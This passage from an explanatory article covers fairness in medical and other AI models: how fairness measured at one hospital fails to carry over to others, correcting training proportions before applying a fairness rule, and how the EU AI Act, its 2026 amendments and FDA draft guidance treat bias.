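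Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on X-rays from elsewhere. Networks with a high AUC in Boston also had one in the other collections, but fairness carried over much less reliably. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. For fluid around the lungs, with fairness measured across age groups, the correlation was 0.98, so choosing the fairest network in Boston would have worked very well. For collapsed lungs, with fairness measured across combinations of sex and race, it was −0.50, so choosing that way would tend to produce larger gaps at the new site.

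Differences between the collections make this less surprising. People over 80 accounted for 15% of the images in Boston, 23% in a collection from Alicante and 5% in one from Hanoi. Enlarged hearts appeared in 15%, 10% and 23% of the images, respectively. A correction that exactly offsets the link between age and disease in one hospital may be too strong or too weak in another.

The models that encoded the least about patients' demographics were often the fairest in new settings, so a developer who can't test at the new hospital could choose between models by how much demographic information they encode. This is a better guide than fairness in the original setting, but not a guarantee. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that monitoring a model in use may be worth more than any guarantee given beforehand.

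### Correcting the proportions before adding a fairness rule

Some of the apparent benefit of a fairness rule can come from correcting an unrepresentative mix of training data. Asiaee and Aryan give the example of a group that makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the patients a model will serve. A rule that requires equal selection rates may happen to increase the group's weight in training, making the model more accurate for the patients it serves.

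Suppose training on the wrong proportions lowers a model's accuracy by 4 points. A fairness rule recovers 3 of those points but separately lowers accuracy by 2. The resulting model is 1 point more accurate than the ordinary one, so the fairness rule seems to improve accuracy. But the model is still 3 points less accurate than one trained on the right proportions. Asiaee and Aryan therefore recommend correcting the proportions first, then measuring how much a fairness rule lowers accuracy relative to the corrected model.

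The best correction usually stops short of the true proportions. If the small group has few examples, a large weight on each makes the model depend too much on their accidental details. With $\pi_{\text{use}}$ for the group's share in use and $\pi_{\text{train}}$ for its share in training, the weight that minimises their bound on the error is

$$\lambda^* = (1-\gamma)\,\pi_{\text{use}} + \gamma\,\pi_{\text{train}}$$

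where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the data grow. If $\gamma$ is 0.25 for a dataset with 100 examples from the small group and 900 from the large one, the group should get a weight of 25%, not 30%. With ten times as much data, $\gamma$ falls to about 0.03 and the weight rises to 29.4%. In practice, a developer would try several values of $\gamma$ and keep the one that works best on held-out data.

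Asiaee and Aryan report that experiments on income data and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, agree with the theory. Their proofs cover relatively simple models. The method aims to minimize average error in use, so the corrected model may still serve the small group badly. Reweighting also does not correct for differences within each group, such as those Yang and colleagues found between hospitals.

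### What the law requires

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit and policing, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the data for such a system to be "sufficiently representative" and to have statistical properties suited to the people on whom it will be used. Providers must look for biases likely to lead to discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and its instructions must state that level and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups.

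These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly because technical standards were not ready. The Act presumes that a company following the official standards meets the corresponding requirements, so those standards may in practice settle what "representative" and "appropriate" mean. By October 2026, only a standard on quality management had come out. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments were largely cosmetic and mainly bought time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, not that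 it protects people too little.

The AI Act's new Article 4a, which is already in force, makes it easier to measure gaps. It lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Providers may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would be insufficient, and they must keep the sensitive data secure and delete them once they have corrected the bias, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 4a also extends the permission to providers and users of other AI systems.

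The deletion rule is awkward given what Yang and colleagues found. If a correction that worked in Boston may fail in Hanoi, a provider has to measure the gap again at each new hospital and will need new sensitive data each time.

Many medical devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold in the United States. Draft guidance that the agency published in January 2025 recommends evaluating how well AI devices perform in relevant patient subgroups. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a recommendation to measure subgroup performance does not set a minimum level.

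Neither the EU's duties nor that draft contains a worst-group standard. Like the planned British duty to test police technology for bias, they concern how developers build, examine and describe a system more than how well it must serve any one group. A provider could train model B on representative data, look for bias, find none and publish 78% for both groups. B would then be acceptable if a regulator considered 78% "appropriate", and the Act does not require the regulator to ask whether a model like C was possible.
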